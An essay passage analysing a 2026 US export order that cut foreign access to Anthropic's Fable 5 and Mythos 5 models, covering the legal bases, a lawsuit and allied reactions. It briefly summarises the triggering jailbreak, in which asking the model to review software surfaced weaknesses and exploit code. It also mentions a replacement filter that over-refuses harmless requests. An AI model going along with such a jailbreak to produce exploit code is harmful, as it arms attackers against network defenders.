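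Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and a large amount of computing power.

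### The security concern and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said publicly that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The official who spoke to Axios said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

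Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor weaknesses. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, and Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order cut foreigners off from an ability they could already get from a Chinese developer.

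Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models it compared, while the government has published no evaluation. Anthropic therefore has the stronger argument about this jailbreak. The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from accessing a model that Anthropic itself considers better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

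Still, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address a faulty safeguard. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and a foreign spy could have borrowed an American's account. The order contained the risk mainly because Anthropic shut out Americans as well. But this also took a useful tool away from people who defend computer networks. More than 170 technology executives made this objection in an open letter, according to DW.

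Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the export order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. In August, a judge in California called the Pentagon's label unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals court in Washington has since ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), but neither ruling shows why Lutnick acted.

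### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department usually changes export rules by publishing a regulation. It can also require one company to get a licence for certain exports, effective immediately, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The first lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown says the government had never used such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

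On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether he had followed the Act's procedure for identifying emerging technology. That procedure includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

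Anthropic objected to the process more than to the power. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The think tank CEPA points out that both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release. Developers therefore have less reason to cooperate with government testers, since cooperating does not assure them that they can keep a model on sale. The order also had no published criteria and no deadline, much like the encryption licensing rules that the *Bernstein* majority rejected.

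### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code, the model runs in a data centre in the United States and sends back an answer, but its weights never leave the data centre. To require a licence, the government has to identify something controlled that Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein, who also wrote about whether weights are speech, considers three possibilities.

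| What the government might control | Whom it would cut off | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreigners who receive or handle the file | Well |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreigners who get past Fable's filters | Arguably |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Poorly |

The weights are the easiest to control because they are the technology itself. The deemed-export rule also covers them. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opened the file, that could be an export to Canada even though nothing crossed a border. But a rule on weights would not affect the programmer in Toronto. Rozenshtein warns that it might instead lock out foreign researchers whom Anthropic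 needed to repair the safeguards.

Some answers might also be controlled technology. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the government already controls some tools for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool might therefore need a licence. If Fable's filters could not reliably stop such answers, the government could argue that it had to block all foreign use as a precaution. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal authority plausible on its face, but his argument for a blanket order depends on who is right about the jailbreak.

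*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves. He did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make. The Commerce Department also said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer nobody has requested gives at most potential access.

The broadest theory, that any use of the model is an export, has the least support. A user never sees Fable's weights, design or source code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website after the order. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use of controlled technology under these rules, which suggests the House thought existing law did not cover such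 use. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

The government's best reply is that access to Fable allows distillation, which might amount to releasing the technology slowly. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek of copying its models this way. In response, the essay compares giving access to Fable with giving someone object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

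That comparison works better for a foreigner in California than for the programmer in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. But Anthropic sends the programmer neither object code nor weights, so the government would still have to explain what Anthropic exported. A law banning AI could avoid this problem by explicitly covering remote use.

### The Berman Amendment

A president who wanted to avoid these questions might use emergency sanctions powers instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block many dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. Sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

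But the Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988, bars the president from using that Act to restrict trade in informational materials, even indirectly. Congress was thinking of books, films and records, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to any format or medium. The president can freeze an Iranian bank's money, for example, but cannot stop an American from buying an Iranian novel. In 2020, judges relied partly on the amendment when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

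The US government accepts that the exemption can limit sanctions on services. In an unrelated case, its *Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cited the exemption as a reason to doubt that sanctions restricted the plaintiffs' work at all. But it is unclear whether the exemption protects AI models. The Harvard essay describes it as covering materials that already exist, and Fable's answer to a question does not exist until someone asks. The weights do already exist, but a court would doubt whether the exemption covers them for the same reasons it would doubt whether they are speech. The exemption also leaves out some material that export law already controls.

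Lutnick avoided the amendment by relying on export law, where the nearest equivalent is an exception for published software and technology. According to the Harvard essay, this exception might have helped Anthropic. The exception fits open-weight models such as Kimi much better, so a ban based on existing export law could exclude them, as the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule did.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

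Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the export and emergency-powers statutes and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion also argued that Fable was informational material under the Berman Amendment.

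Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". That is hard to believe, since Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. The suit also faced a serious legal obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts review agency decisions. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had clearly exceeded his authority or violated the Constitution. Its strongest argument would have been that answering a prompt is not an export.

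Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on any of this, so the department can still claim the same power over the next model. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

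### What allied governments said and did

Two days after the order, on his way to a G7 summit in France, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that he also said Canadian and American officials were sharing information well and that Washington had raised concerns about the models. Canada, an ally with good access to American officials, had still concluded that it needed other suppliers.

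At the summit on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to regain access by leading talks with other leaders and technology executives about releasing the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). In *Dependence Day?*, France's council on AI and digital policy (the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique) called the episode Europe's wake-up call and compared the American government's approach to Chinese state control.

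The European Commission said it was examining the order's practical effects on European users, according to Omni's *Kanada efter AI-stoppet*. Several politicians wanted faster action. Mail.ru's *Запрет США на доступ к Anthropic вызвал тревогу в Европе и Канаде* reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government might cut off overnight.

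The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release and was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order therefore stopped an allied government from checking for the dangers that worried the US government. Mythos returned on 26 June only for American organisations, so Britain, Germany, Japan and other allies still had no access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing its international partners' access with the US government.

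In *The Anthropic episode*, French law professor Théodore Christakis argues that Europeans should not treat the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He allows that it may have been a reasonable security measure or a disproportionate one. The brief shutdown also affected Americans, which supports his view that the order was not aimed at Europeans. But a French hospital choosing software has to plan for an interruption whether or not anyone intends to harm France.

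### Whether customers moved to other suppliers

Within days of the order, journalists pointed to Mistral as a European alternative and reported that it was in talks to raise €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion. Talks of that size had almost certainly begun before the order, so they are poor evidence that it moved money to Europe. Carney's call to diversify was only a plan, and Macron was seeking more access to American models.

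Chinese open-weight models were already gaining users before June, according to the OpenRouter figures that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite, so the order did not start that trend. Froman predicted that the order would push some countries towards these models.

An 18-day interruption may also have been too short to change many contracts, especially since customers could keep using Anthropic's older models. So far, the public evidence is mainly plans and forecasts. A comparison of foreign and American customers' spending before and after June would be better evidence. If foreign customers moved away from American models faster than Americans did, the order would be a likely cause.

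### Why the order worked so quickly

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled the weights, was subject to American law and obeyed, although it disputed the reason for the order. The United States could probably act as fast against any closed American model. A similar letter to Moonshot, a Chinese company with open-weight models, would have achieved little.

The order also did not ban development, and Anthropic kept training new models. A ban would have to stop that work for years. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June partly because a long block on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry, and a ban on development would damage that confidence far more.

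Allies might resent a ban less than the June order in one respect, because a ban would apply to Americans too. The order, as Lutnick wrote it, let Americans keep models that it denied to Canadians and Britons. But if those countries respond by building their own frontier models, they will have more to give up when the United States asks them to join a ban.
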